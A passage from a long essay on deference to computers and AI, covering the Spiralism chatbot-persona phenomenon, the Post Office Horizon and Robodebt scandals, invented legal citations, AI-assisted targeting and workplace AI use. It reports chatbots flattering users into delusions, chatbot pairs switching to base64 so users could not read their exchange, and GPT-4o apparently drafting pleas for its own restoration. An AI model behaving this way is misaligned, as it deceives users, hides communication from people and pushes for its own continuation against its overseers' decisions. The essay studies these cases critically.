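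By July some users had stopped writing their own posts. They pasted their chatbot's text into Reddit and pasted the replies from another user's chatbot back to their own, so that the two programs could converse. "We are being used as copy and paste bots," one of them joked. In one exchange the chatbots switched to base64, a standard text encoding that hardly anyone can read by eye. Lopez decoded the messages and found a rule against violence and a publicity plan of three posts a day on X, one Reddit comment a day and two articles a week on Medium. Lopez presumes that the users no longer knew what they were posting. If so, their deference went further than accepting a wrong answer, because they were publishing messages they had no way to assess.

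### What the figures count

Lopez's numbers come from her own reading of public posts. By September 2025 she had searched about half of the forums in a directory of such communities and recorded 115 cases, all on Reddit. She guessed then that there were between 2,000 and tens of thousands of cases in total. She later estimated that Spiralism had at some time in 2025 reached roughly 10,000 cases on Reddit and four other platforms, according to TechRepublic's *What Is Spiralism?* (2026), which draws on a report in The Verge. That would be about one case for every 80,000 of ChatGPT's weekly users at the time.

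The estimate leaves out people who never post. One reader of Lopez's article pointed out that most people write little or nothing online, so the true number could exceed a million unless Spiral personas make their users post more. They may well do so, since many of the accounts had been dormant and Lopez thought that perhaps 30% were new. But some people may have opened a new account to keep an odd interest separate from the rest of their lives.

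Lopez's follow-up, *Parasitic AI* (CivAI, March 2026), reports that about 30% of cases led to a project. Projects were therefore less typical than she first thought, since her first article had called them a very consistent development. If she based the percentage on the 115 cases, it represents about 35 people.

She also reports that about half of the accounts she tracked stopped posting about the Spiral after OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o on 7 August 2025. The model came back within days, so its absence alone does not explain well a decline that lasted months. But GPT-5 remained the default and only paying subscribers could switch back, so many users lost the older model for good. Others may have got bored. Separating these explanations would require knowing how many people abandon any new online enthusiasm within a few months. In August 2026 Lopez said that about half of the accounts she had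 originally recorded were still active and devoted to the subject. Few of the people who kept posting through the first months therefore seem to have stopped later, even though posts about Spiralism dropped sharply when OpenAI retired GPT-4o again in February 2026.

Lopez thinks the people most at risk are those who use psychedelics or a lot of cannabis, those with a mental illness, neurodivergence or a brain injury, and those already interested in mysticism. To her surprise, romantic role-play with a chatbot did not seem to matter. She inferred this from what people chose to post, without comparing them with equally heavy users who never became Spiralists.

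### Three routes

People can become Spiralists through other people. Gizmodo summarises a Rolling Stone report on a community that shares codes and symbols from its members' chatbots and has built a sort of religion around them. But Brinsa (2026), citing The Verge's reporting in *A Religion With No Church*, notes that many Spiralist accounts attracted little or no engagement. Ordinary Reddit forums quickly removed the posts, so users created their own forums, where most readers presumably believed already. That would have limited recruitment, although a few popular accounts could still have drawn in many people.

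Spiralism can also spread when someone pastes a seed prompt into a chatbot. Language models continue the text they are given, so a prompt that describes an awakened being tends to produce replies in that being's voice. Those replies then become part of the text the model continues. Brinsa describes Stanford University research on delusional conversations, which found that a chatbot's earlier statements were the strongest single influence on what it wrote later. Lopez tried a few seed prompts on ChatGPT after the move to GPT-5, and they worked about half the time.

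It is unclear how much a seed prompt contributes. One of Lopez's readers compared it to a prion, a misfolded protein that makes other proteins misfold. A prion transmits hardly any information, because the other proteins could already fold that way. A seed prompt might likewise trigger a persona that the model could already produce, in which case many different prompts would have the same result. Another reader, who had been through a Spiralist episode, had asked a chatbot to condense its persona into a short text. This reader reported that the text recreated the same persona in GPT-4o, Gemini, Grok, Claude and Kimi, though models that reason at length before answering soon dropped it. If so, the text carried real detail, but the only person who judged the likeness had recently believed in the persona.

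The remaining possibility is that users with no connection to one another get the same themes because they use the same model. The timing supports this, since a belief that passes from person to person usually spreads slowly at first, but Lopez found almost no cases before January 2025 and a sudden surge at the start of April. She suspects that an update to GPT-4o on 27 March caused the surge. It started before OpenAI released the flattering update that it withdrew at the end of April, and before the 10 April feature that let ChatGPT draw on past chats. Some users were also upset to see others post insights that they thought they had reached with their own chatbot. They suspected theft, but a model that gives everyone similar insights would explain the overlap.

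Other models have shown similar tendencies. Anthropic found that conversations between two copies of Claude Opus 4 tended to drift towards mysticism, and one message began and ended with rows of spiral emojis. Lopez produced Spiralist behaviour in Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model. Its training data ended in August 2024, before Spiralism took off, so it could not have learned the behaviour from Spiralists' posts. But Lopez was trying to bring the behaviour out, so her test doesn't show that the model would start it by itself.

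Religion Watch's *Self-generated spirituality by AI?* describes an earlier case, in which a GPT model often began to write about a goddess called Leilan when someone typed the name "petertodd". By late 2024 the stories about her had attracted speculators, and there was a Leilan cryptocurrency.

Separate users may also push their chatbots in the same direction without knowing it. Research by Anthropic, summarised by TechRepublic, found that emotional disclosures and philosophical questions about a model's identity moved models away from their usual assistant persona, while conversations about coding and writing had much less effect. A lonely person who asks a chatbot at length what it really is may therefore get much the same reply as a stranger who asked the same question. Brinsa recounts a BBC report on Adam Hourican, a former civil servant in Northern Ireland who talked for hours a day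 to Ani, a character in xAI's chatbot Grok. Ani reportedly told him that he had helped it approach full consciousness. Spiralism has the same theme, though nothing in Brinsa's account suggests that Hourican had met any Spiralists.

Lopez believes most personas appeared spontaneously, but in the few transcripts she found, the user had often begun with a seed prompt. People may forget where they picked up a phrase, or prefer to think their chatbot awakened by itself.

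Chatbots may sometimes give strangers the same vocabulary because one person wrote it. Anyone can make a custom version of ChatGPT by adding instructions and documents, which its users normally don't see, so thousands of people could mistake one person's writing for an independent discovery by the AI. The influencer Robert Edward Grant released a version called The Architect that promised to reveal cosmic secrets. Mindplex's *AI chatbots spark shared mystical beliefs online* reports that the maker of one such bot advertises a newer version as "ChatGPT for the soul". According to SPZh's *New “religion” centered on faith in AI emerging in the world*, OpenAI removed The Architect for breaking its rules and later restored it, and believers took its return as proof that it was independent. An ordinary decision by OpenAI's staff would explain the return equally well.

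### Why the number of cases does not reveal the route

Even an exact count of Spiralists would not show how many of them had caught the belief from someone else. Suppose that each case leads, on average, to 0.8 further cases, through conversation or through a seed prompt. The figure of 0.8 is invented for illustration, since nobody has measured it. One person who starts independently then leads to 0.8 further cases, those lead to 0.64 more, and so on:

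1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 + … = 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5

If each independent start led to five cases in total, 10,000 cases would need only 2,000 independent starts. That rate is invented, and other rates would fit the same total equally well.

| Further cases per case (invented) | Total cases per independent start | Independent starts behind 10,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10,000 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 5,000 |
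| 0.8 | 5 | 2,000 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 500 |

In the top row, Spiralism comes entirely from the models and nobody converts anyone, while in the bottom row, 95% of the people involved got it from someone else. The remedies would differ too. If the top row were right, removing seed prompts from Reddit would achieve nothing, but changing the model would stop new cases at once. If the bottom row were right and the model were changed so that it no longer produced the persona unprompted, people would still pass Spiralism on to each other, and each round of transmission would be only 5% smaller than the last.

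Lopez found new cases that seemed to have begun after 7 August 2025. They could have come from transmission, from GPT-4o after its return, or from another model. To tell these apart, researchers would have to interview users about what they had read beforehand and see the first messages of their chats. Lopez agreed with her readers that interviews would help.

### The comparison with parasites

Lopez calls the relationship between user and persona parasitic when it harms the user, but stresses that a parasite need not intend anything. She estimates that most Spiral personas are harmful, mainly because they reinforce false beliefs, but that psychosis is uncommon and some cases seem harmless or even helpful. She is personally invested in the personas. She takes seriously the possibility that they have feelings, and she keeps an archive of them in the hope of running them again one day.

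A reader who goes by nostalgebraist objected that someone who believes a sentient being is trapped and suffering will naturally post its messages, so the behaviour may just be misguided altruism. Nostalgebraist compared describing Spiralists as hosts to describing Christians as people infected by a text that makes them build churches, without mentioning what Christians believe. Lopez replied that many users were also acting out of an inflated sense of their own importance, which the AI had planted and reinforced. Other readers thought the AI had more likely amplified a sense of importance that was already there.

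Nostalgebraist is right that the users' reasons matter. On this view, what they do would be decent if their beliefs were true, and they aren't obeying a master. Their mistake is accepting a chatbot's description of its own inner life. A chatbot may have a good record on tax or medicine, but that record isn't evidence about whether it suffers.

*Persona Parasitology*, a response from early 2026, defends the comparison but argues that the parasite is the underlying pattern of text, and that the persona is a symptom. A persona could then be sincerely kind while the pattern spreads at its users' expense. Biologists expect parasites that depend on a long relationship with one host to be milder than those that can leave the host behind. By analogy, the article predicts that a private companion will do less harm than a persona that gets its user to post constantly. Text written to enter training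 data could be the most harmful, because it can spread as long as the user is well enough to upload it.

Unlike most commentary on Spiralism, the article makes a testable prediction that distinct variants will develop for different routes and audiences. It says that if the phenomenon still looks uniform in late 2026, that will count against strong selection. Press accounts from August and September 2026 still describe a single movement with one set of themes, but they are only mild evidence against the prediction because they mostly look back at 2025.

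### The campaign to restore GPT-4o

When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, many Spiralists grieved as if a friend or lover had died. They were a small part of the #keep4o protest. Within days, OpenAI made the model available again to paying subscribers. An OpenAI employee known online as "roon" said that GPT-4o had clearly written many of the messages asking for its return.

Lopez first thought it was luck that the model had attracted such loyal defenders, and later became less sure. But people who like a chatbot enough to campaign for it will probably also use it to draft their letters, so we would expect messages in GPT-4o's style whether or not the model had encouraged anyone to write. To show that it had, someone would need the conversations that came before the letters.

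Huiqian Lai of Syracuse University analysed 1,482 social media posts from the campaign. Some users had built GPT-4o into their work, and others had come to see it as a companion. Lai found that losing the choice of model turned private complaints into a collective protest about users' rights. Such a protest doesn't require deference, since people can want a familiar tool back or miss a companion without believing everything it tells them.

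The campaign kept GPT-4o available for about six more months. OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026 despite renewed protests, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of its released models. Lopez thinks the promise was wise, partly because future models might otherwise become desperate to survive and copy GPT-4o's apparent success in winning human defenders.

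### Moltbook and Crustafarianism

In late January 2026, a social network called Moltbook opened for AI agents, with humans allowed only to watch. Hyde (2026) reports in *Prophet bots* that within four days the network had 1.5 million registered accounts, more than 62,000 posts and 2.3 million comments. The agents soon appeared to have founded a religion, Crustafarianism, with a website for its "Church of Molt". The crustacean theme came from the lobster mascot of OpenClaw, the software that ran many of the agents.

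The agents may have done little of this by themselves. At most about 4% of the accounts wrote a post of their own. The security company Wiz found that about 17,000 people controlled the 1.5 million agents, and that nothing prevented a human from posting as an agent. People also write the instructions that give an agent its personality and goals. The blogger Kevin Meyer, in *When Machines Dream of Gods*, accepts that humans seeded the content and shaped the outcome, but thinks this makes Crustafarianism more like a human religion, because interested parties have always guided human religions too. He may be right, but an agent's posts about a sacred lobster are not evidence that any person believes in one. Crustafarianism mainly adds to the evidence that language models readily produce religious text, especially when someone is watching and hoping for it.

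### How people left

Lopez found that people most often broke away when their chatbot told them a lie too blatant to ignore. One Reddit user apologised for all their earlier posts and said none of the claims in them had been accurate. Another had believed for six months that their AI might be conscious. Then Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out and challenged ChatGPT's claims more firmly than earlier models had. When the user asked ChatGPT whether any of it had been real, it answered, "We thought that's what you wanted." CivAI's article warns that this confession was probably sycophantic too. The chatbot had agreed with the user's belief and then just as readily with their doubts, so neither answer was good evidence about whether it was conscious.

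A second chatbot also helped Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter in Toronto whose delusion was mathematical rather than Spiralist. A question about pi in May 2025 led ChatGPT to tell him that he was creating a new framework for understanding the world, according to an NPR report carried by Michigan Public (2026). The New York Times reported that he began to doubt this after Google's Gemini told him that his discovery was almost certainly not real. Second opinions from chatbots often fail, but Gemini did not have weeks of its own earlier replies to stay consistent with.

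The reader who had recreated one persona in several models gave Lopez the most detailed account of an episode, which began in April 2025, when the reader set out to study AI personas, and lasted until about late June. They hardly ate, felt invincible and wrote blog posts about an impossible theory of physics. They broke an arm skateboarding and felt no pain. To get out of this state, they repeated "the moon is cheese" to remind themselves that the chatbot would affirm any statement, however absurd.

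Another reader replied that this was textbook mania and that the writer should see a psychologist. The writer recalled other symptoms, such as impulsively buying piles of books on the occult, and conceded that mania fitted well, but later said it was mania "plus other stuff". The writer still believed they could enter and leave the state at will, which the other reader disputed.

Ridicule seems to work less well than this kind of contradiction. One user, who did not mention recovering, told Lopez's readers that people on a ChatGPT forum had bullied them badly and that they now talked to hardly anyone except AI, which never judged them.

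This account, quoted in CivAI's article, comes from one person who already had depression, so it cannot establish what ridicule does in general. But it fits the history of the Spiralist forums, which users often set up after other communities shut down their posts, and where they met less disagreement. Brooks and others who came through similar experiences have instead turned to a support group, where they can talk to people who know what it was like and no longer hold those beliefs.

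## How institutions come to rely on computers they do not check

An institution can defer to a computer that nobody who works there admires. Suppose a city council buys software that looks for overpaid housing benefit. Managers have told councillors how much it will save, so staff start each case from the software's figure for the overpayment instead of working out their own. A tenant who disputes the figure needs to know how the software reached it, but only the council and its supplier can see the records. A clerk who suspects a fault must raise it with the managers who chose the software, and falls behind colleagues who simply process the results. After a few years, hardly anyone has successfully challenged a figure, and the council cites this as evidence that the software works, although successful challenges would be just as rare if the figures were often wrong.

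### The Post Office and Horizon

Something close to this happened at the British Post Office. In 1999 it began to replace paper accounts in its branches with Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu. Subpostmasters, who were self-employed, ran most of the branches. Their contracts made them liable for losses caused by their own carelessness or error, and the Post Office treated nearly every shortfall that Horizon showed as a loss of this kind.

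Some of the shortfalls did not exist. One fault was discovered in 2015 at Dalmellington in Scotland, where a screen froze while a subpostmaster was recording an £8,000 cash transfer. Each further key press recorded the transfer again, so Horizon showed £32,000 instead of £8,000. Fujitsu staff could also alter a branch's accounts remotely, although the Post Office denied this for years.

Subpostmasters could see that their accounts didn't balance, but not why. Jo Hamilton, who ran a village branch in Hampshire, watched a shortfall of about £2,000 double as she followed the helpline's instructions. She later pleaded guilty to false accounting after the Post Office agreed to drop a charge of theft. Helpline staff told many callers that nobody else had the problem. Lee Castleton of Bridlington called the helpline 91 times about shortfalls that reached about £25,000. When the Post Office sued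 him, he could not afford a lawyer. He lost, and the judge ordered him to pay £321,000 in costs, which bankrupted him. Alan Bates, who refused to accept liability for unexplained shortfalls in Llandudno, lost his contract in 2003.

The Post Office could bring its own prosecutions in England and Wales, so it was the alleged victim, the investigator and the prosecutor. In 2010 a jury convicted Seema Misra of stealing about £74,000, and she went to prison while pregnant. Her lawyers had argued that Horizon might be at fault, but their expert never got the full data. A Post Office lawyer celebrated the verdict in an email and hoped it would dissuade others from "jumping on the Horizon bashing bandwagon". From then on, the conviction was used as evidence that Horizon was sound.

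The public inquiry into the scandal published the first volume of its report in July 2025. According to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, prosecutors asserted or implied in every case that Horizon's data was wholly reliable. Estimates of the number of people wrongly prosecuted range from more than 900, according to BCS (2025), the professional body for computing, to about 1,000 in The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides*. Thousands more had paid for losses that never happened. The inquiry's chairman, Sir Wyn Williams, found a real possibility that 13 people had killed themselves as a result of the scandal. By the time the Post Office published *We apologise unreservedly*, compensation schemes had paid over £1.2 billion to 9,100 people.

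Bates and 554 others sued, and in December 2019 the High Court ruled that the original version of Horizon had not been "remotely robust". The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, and Parliament quashed most of the rest by statute in 2024. Some cases remain open. The government's benefits department had separately prosecuted about 100 subpostmasters with the Post Office's support. Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026) describes delays in reviewing those convictions.

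Some of the people who defended Horizon may not have trusted it. *Learning lessons from the past*, by Hobby and Yerby, recounts that lawyers at the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry called the Post Office's and Fujitsu's defence of the system "wicked" and "dishonest". The inquiry also examined what senior executives knew and when, according to its *Post Office Horizon Inquiry Volume 1 Rapid Read* (2025). Any executives who knew about the faults were relying on judges, juries and junior colleagues to trust a system that they themselves had reason to doubt.

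### The presumption that computers work

English law made that easier. A 1984 statute required prosecutors who relied on computer evidence to show that the computer had been working properly. The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, thought this impractical for modern systems and recommended repeal in 1997. It relied partly on the view that most computer errors are either immediately obvious or caused by someone entering the wrong data. Parliament repealed the rule in 1999, with effect from 2000, as Horizon was spreading through the branches.

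Since then courts have presumed that a computer was working correctly unless someone produces evidence that it wasn't. For a speed camera this saves time and rarely does harm. But to rebut the presumption, a subpostmaster needed error logs that Fujitsu held, and had no way of knowing which logs to ask for. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* says the presumption was always questionable because the Law Commission's conclusions were wrong. The Horizon faults support this, since a false shortfall looks just like a real one.

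Reform has been slow. The Ministry of Justice called for evidence on the presumption in early 2025, and wanted to treat software-generated evidence differently from material that software only records, such as a text message. Later that year Solicitors Journal still described the presumption as current law and called for urgent reform. It also cited reports that the courts service had covered up a bug that caused evidence to be lost or overwritten.

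Abolishing the presumption would not be enough. The Post Office had statements from Fujitsu engineers and could probably have used them to meet its burden under the old rule. Paul Marshall, a barrister who represented some of the subpostmasters, and several computer scientists have proposed that anyone who relies on computer evidence should first disclose the system's known errors and how its operator manages them. That would give defendants the information they lacked, but only if the operator keeps honest records.

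### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme did similar damage without a software fault. From 2015 the government used it to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. The tax office had figures for people's yearly earnings, but benefits depended on their earnings in each fortnight. The software divided the yearly figure by 26 and compared the result with what people had reported.

Take a woman who earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half. Her A$26,000 total was correctly averaged to A$1,000 a fortnight, but the average couldn't show when she had earned the money. She therefore appeared to have hidden A$1,000 of income in each of the 13 fortnights when she had truthfully reported none.

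Officers used to check discrepancies with employers before raising a debt. Under Robodebt, recipients had to disprove the debt themselves, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. The department sent about as many letters in a week as it had once handled cases in a year. The scheme raised about A$1.7 billion in unlawful debts against more than 430,000 people.

The Royal Commission into the scheme, led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023 and called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Lawyers in the social services department had warned in 2014 that averaging did not fit the legislation, but the proposal that went to Cabinet left this out. The Commission found that Scott Morrison, then the responsible minister, had allowed Cabinet to be misled, a finding he rejects. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears benefit appeals,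 ruled that averaging could not prove a debt. The department did not appeal or change its practice, and other recipients didn't learn of the ruling because such rulings were not public. The government did not renew Carney's appointment that year. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, told her superiors that the scheme was raising false debts, but they made no real change and she left.

Few people in this account trusted a computer too much. Officials had promised large savings, and checking each debt would have reduced them. The Post Office had a similar interest in recovering shortfalls. When a system's mistakes bring in money for the organisation that runs it, the organisation's managers have little reason to look for them, and the people who do have a reason are outside the organisation.

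### Invented cases in court

Courts have dealt with AI's mistakes much faster than with Horizon's, largely because the other side can check them. Language models sometimes hallucinate, producing plausible references to cases that don't exist. In the first prominent example, *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two New York lawyers filed a brief citing at least six decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When the court asked for copies, they supplied texts that ChatGPT had also made up, according to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*. Judge Kevin Castel fined them and their firm $5,000, more for standing by the fake decisions than for citing them in the first place.

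Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, uses this database to track decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on such material. It held 712 decisions in late December 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025) and 2,334 by 23 November 2026 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026). The number of new cases seems to be falling, from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Those four figures and the 712 add up to only 2,102, which suggests Charlotin has since found more than 200 earlier decisions. The recent counts will therefore probably rise too, but the decline may well remain, since AI use in law has grown while the counts have dropped. Charlotin credits better models for the decline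 and doesn't consider hallucinations a major problem.

*How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) notes that most of the decisions involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers. Someone who cannot afford a lawyer may have no better source than a chatbot. Lawyers have less excuse, and some of them act for the state. In Britain, a senior Crown prosecutor cited a precedent that did not exist to the High Court. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026) quotes a report that the Guardian understood the precedent to have come from an AI answer generated during an internet search. The barrister Matthew Lee counts 100 suspected and confirmed cases in Britain in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026).

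In another case, a police officer gave Microsoft's Copilot interviews with a victim's mother and asked it for the most "tear-jerking" statement possible. The officer was trusting Copilot to write something moving, not something accurate. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report, says that appeal judges condemned the practice but let the offender's four-year sentence stand.

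Anyone with the citation can discover an invented case in minutes, but other errors take longer to find. Hicks describes tests in which even the strongest models sometimes gave up points their client could have won, or relied on decisions that other courts had set aside. Checking that the cases exist would not reveal these errors, because the cases are real. Finding them takes a lawyer who knows both the law and the client, and many people use AI to avoid paying for one.

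### AI-assisted targeting in the Iran war

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, an American strike hit a girls' elementary school in Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that it killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children, though other reports give slightly different numbers. US forces were using the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence and helps select targets. The software helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

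*How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) explains that the site had changed but nobody had adequately updated the military's intelligence record. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) says that Pentagon investigators blamed the outdated record, old satellite images and reliance on AI-assisted targeting. The headline of IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) oversimplifies, since the article also lists cuts to the staff who work to prevent civilian harm. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November, so outsiders cannot settle the dispute.

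Both sides could be partly right. If a record still lists a school as the military site it used to be, software that processes the record correctly will recommend striking the school. Bloomberg reported that Maven recommended the school as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Retired general David Petraeus believes that a human made the final decision. But a human who checked the recommendation against the same old record would have found that they matched. Only separate information, such as a recent photograph, could have exposed the mistake.

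The pace left little time to look for it. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. Many people review targets at once and planners choose some in advance, so 86 seconds is not the time any one target received. Still, Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" window in which to review the intelligence. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026) argues that analysts must know when to question a machine's recommendations, which is hard if they have no time to question most of them.

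People might not have chosen better without AI. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. The ship's computers had correctly recorded the aircraft as climbing, while crew members under stress reported that it was descending. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) argues that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. A rise in deaths does not show that Maven caused them, because deaths also depend on the number of strikes. To judge the system, the military would need to investigate what its strikes hit, with and without AI. Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that checking afterwards matters more than whether a human or a machine decides.

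### AI at work

Managers increasingly tell staff to use AI. Tobi Lütke, the head of the e-commerce company Shopify, wrote to employees in April 2025 that he now expected them to use AI and that it would count in their performance reviews. Teams that wanted more staff would first have to show why AI could not do the work. Brian Armstrong, the head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, said later that year that he had dismissed engineers who, without good reason, failed to sign up for AI coding tools within days.

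Milder encouragement from employers also seems to increase chatbot use. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations that AI was likely to affect. Among those whose employers encouraged them to use chatbots, 83% had done so, compared with 47% of the others. Some of the gap may exist because employers encourage chatbots where the tools are most useful and often provide training.

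AI use can also spread through an institution without an order from management. Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye (2026) spent eight months studying an American technology company with about 200 employees, which paid for AI tools but did not require anyone to use them. Staff took on tasks that had belonged to other people. Designers and product managers, for example, began to write code, and engineers then spent more time reviewing and correcting their colleagues' AI-assisted work.

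Colleagues can also discourage people from using AI, or at least from admitting it. In four experiments with more than 4,400 people, Jessica Reif, Richard Larrick and Jack Soll (2025) found that people who used AI expected others to see them as lazier and less competent, and that others did see them that way. In a hiring task, however, evaluators who often used AI did not share this bias. If the same is true in offices, the penalty should shrink as AI becomes common there, and people will have less reason to hide their use.

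People can use AI without believing what it tells them. An engineer who must open a coding tool every day can ignore its suggestions. A 2025 survey by Nicole Gillespie and colleagues at the University of Melbourne, with the accounting firm KPMG, covered both use and trust among over 48,000 people in 47 countries. Of the employees who used AI at work, 66% said they had relied on its output without evaluating it, and 56% said they had made mistakes because of it. Yet only 46% of all respondents were willing to trust AI systems, and half of employees feared being left behind if they didn't use AI. The questions went to different groups, so the figures can't be compared directly, but they suggest that many people accept answers from a system they don't especially trust.

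An employee who submits AI output despite doubting it seems to be complying with managers, or meeting a deadline, more than trusting AI. If a manager assumes that AI will halve the time a report takes, the employee may have no time left to check it. A client who receives a wrong report is no better off because the employee doubted it. Researchers could separate these motives from trust by giving some employees more time, or telling them that nobody is monitoring their AI use, and counting the wrong answers they still accept.

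### An author must explain the paper

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading computer science conference, has tried to stop people from submitting work they do not understand. AI can now solve important open problems in the field, so a person can submit a significant result without understanding the problem or why anyone studies it. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says the organisers expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions for the 2027 conference, up from about 800 in each of the two previous years. They received 1,665, according to STOC's public list.

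The new rules allow authors and reviewers to use AI but require them to disclose how. Authors must be human, must give up anonymity and may appear on no more than five papers. Each paper also needs a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which at least one author appears and explains the main ideas, their context and the hardest steps. Authors may use AI to prepare the slides, but STOC's *Author Video Instructions* forbid an AI-generated presentation. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor. Watching every video once would take at least 555 hours.

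This does not test whether a theorem is true, because a computer-checked proof can be correct even if no author understands it, and a good speaker can explain an incorrect proof. The organisers want authors who can answer questions at the conference, because its purpose is to let researchers learn from one another. They call the rules experiments, and it is too early to know how well reviewers can tell whether authors understand their work or have only rehearsed their answers.

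Through the video, STOC also rightly requires people who want a result accepted to show that they understand it. The Post Office instead made subpostmasters explain figures that came from someone else's system. It could have applied the same rule by making its investigators explain how a loss had happened before they charged anyone.

### Human review as a safeguard

Governments and companies often promise that a person will review what a computer recommends. The legal scholar Ben Green, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), examined 41 policies that call for such review and concluded that people often cannot do what the policies expect of them. They follow bad recommendations, as research on automation bias shows, and they overrule good ones. Green also argues that the promise of review makes faulty systems easier to adopt and shifts blame from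 the agency and its supplier to a junior official. He proposes that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all, show by experiment that the planned oversight works, and get public approval before using the algorithm.

As a system improves, its reviewers have fewer errors to catch and more correct decisions to overturn by mistake. Suppose a system makes 100 errors in 10,000 decisions, and a reviewer catches half of them but also wrongly overturns 2% of the 9,900 correct decisions. The reviewer removes 50 errors and adds 198, so the total rises from 100 to 248. If the reviewer can only send doubtful cases for further investigation, the 198 mistakes take up time but don't add errors, and review may be worthwhile.

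Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price (2023) reply that catching errors is only one reason to involve a person. A reviewer may also be there to hear someone's side, give reasons for a decision or take responsibility for it, and a law should specify which of these purposes the reviewer serves. Johann Laux, who studies AI regulation at Oxford, accepts that reviewers may be incompetent or biased but thinks institutions can plan for this, for example by having several people decide together and letting outsiders scrutinise them. Neither reply justifies relying on a lone official who has two minutes to review a case and click "approve". Green's demand for evidence that review works would still be sensible in both cases.

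Some reviewers do catch errors. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, software scores calls reporting possible child neglect to help staff decide which ones to investigate. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova (2020) studied a period when a technical glitch made the software display some wrong scores. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overruling it required a supervisor's approval. They did not know about the glitch, but they could compare the score with the caller's allegations and the family's records.

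## Loyalty to AI companies, founders and movements

Many people at AI companies care intensely about what they are building, whereas few people at the Post Office loved its Horizon software. Some also have leaders who tell them their work will decide humanity's future. People can be devoted without deferring uncritically, as when a nurse who believes in a hospital's mission reports a surgeon's mistakes. Devotion becomes dangerous when people stop checking a leader's claims because they share the leader's cause. This also matters to outsiders, who can't see a company's unreleased models and depend partly on its staff to notice problems and speak up.

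### How charisma works in an organisation

In Weber's account, charismatic leaders have authority because followers believe in their exceptional gifts. In a company, that belief usually comes with a mission. Suppose a founder tells employees that their work will end cancer. If they believe it, even an ordinary objection, such as that the trials are too hasty, seems to put lives at risk. If they also think that only this founder can succeed, opposing the founder feels like opposing the cure. After a few years of turning down better-paid jobs and missing their children's birthdays, they find it painful to conclude that the founder was wrong. New recruits take these sacrifices as evidence for the cause, though they are evidence of how strongly colleagues believe in it.

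Research on communes partly supports the idea that sacrifice builds commitment. In 1972 the sociologist Rosabeth Moss Kanter compared 30 nineteenth-century American communes and found that the long-lived ones had generally asked members to give up more. But when Richard Sosis and Eric Bressler (2003) studied 83 communes, they found that greater demands on members were associated with longer survival only in the religious ones. Asking for sacrifices may therefore build less devotion in a company than in a religious group.

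*Some Memories of Early Anthropic* (Vendrov, 2026) describes a leader's personal influence and a request for sacrifice. In 2022, Vendrov was unsure whether to accept a junior job at Anthropic. One of the co-founders told him that "the serious people" in Washington were watching AI closely, spoke to the co-founder regularly and trusted him. Vendrov had only the co-founder's word for this, but now thinks he decided to join at that moment. A recruiter also asked whether he would like to pledge two-thirds of his shares to charity, as all the co-founders had done. Such a pledge may bind people to the mission, but it also leaves them with less money to lose if they criticise the company. Vendrov wrote from memory, years later, and warns that his experience does not describe Anthropic as a whole.

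Weber thought that pure charisma could not last. Followers want steady incomes and families, and the leader eventually dies or leaves, so followers turn the leader's personal authority into custom, or into rules and offices. Weber called this *routinization*. Followers may come to see charisma as belonging to the office. Catholics, for example, accept a sacrament from a priest whatever they think of him personally. Routinization can make deference more reasonable, because rules give people grounds to object that do not depend on the leader's favour. It can also attract people who care little about the mission.

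Anthropic may be going through this change. Its founders feared that AI could end humanity, and it is now a public company worth $1 trillion. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes tension between its true believers and those who hoped to profit from its stock market listing. The believers include effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Nolan also reports a bitter split between the company and the AI safety movement that helped create it.

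### OpenAI's 2023 crisis

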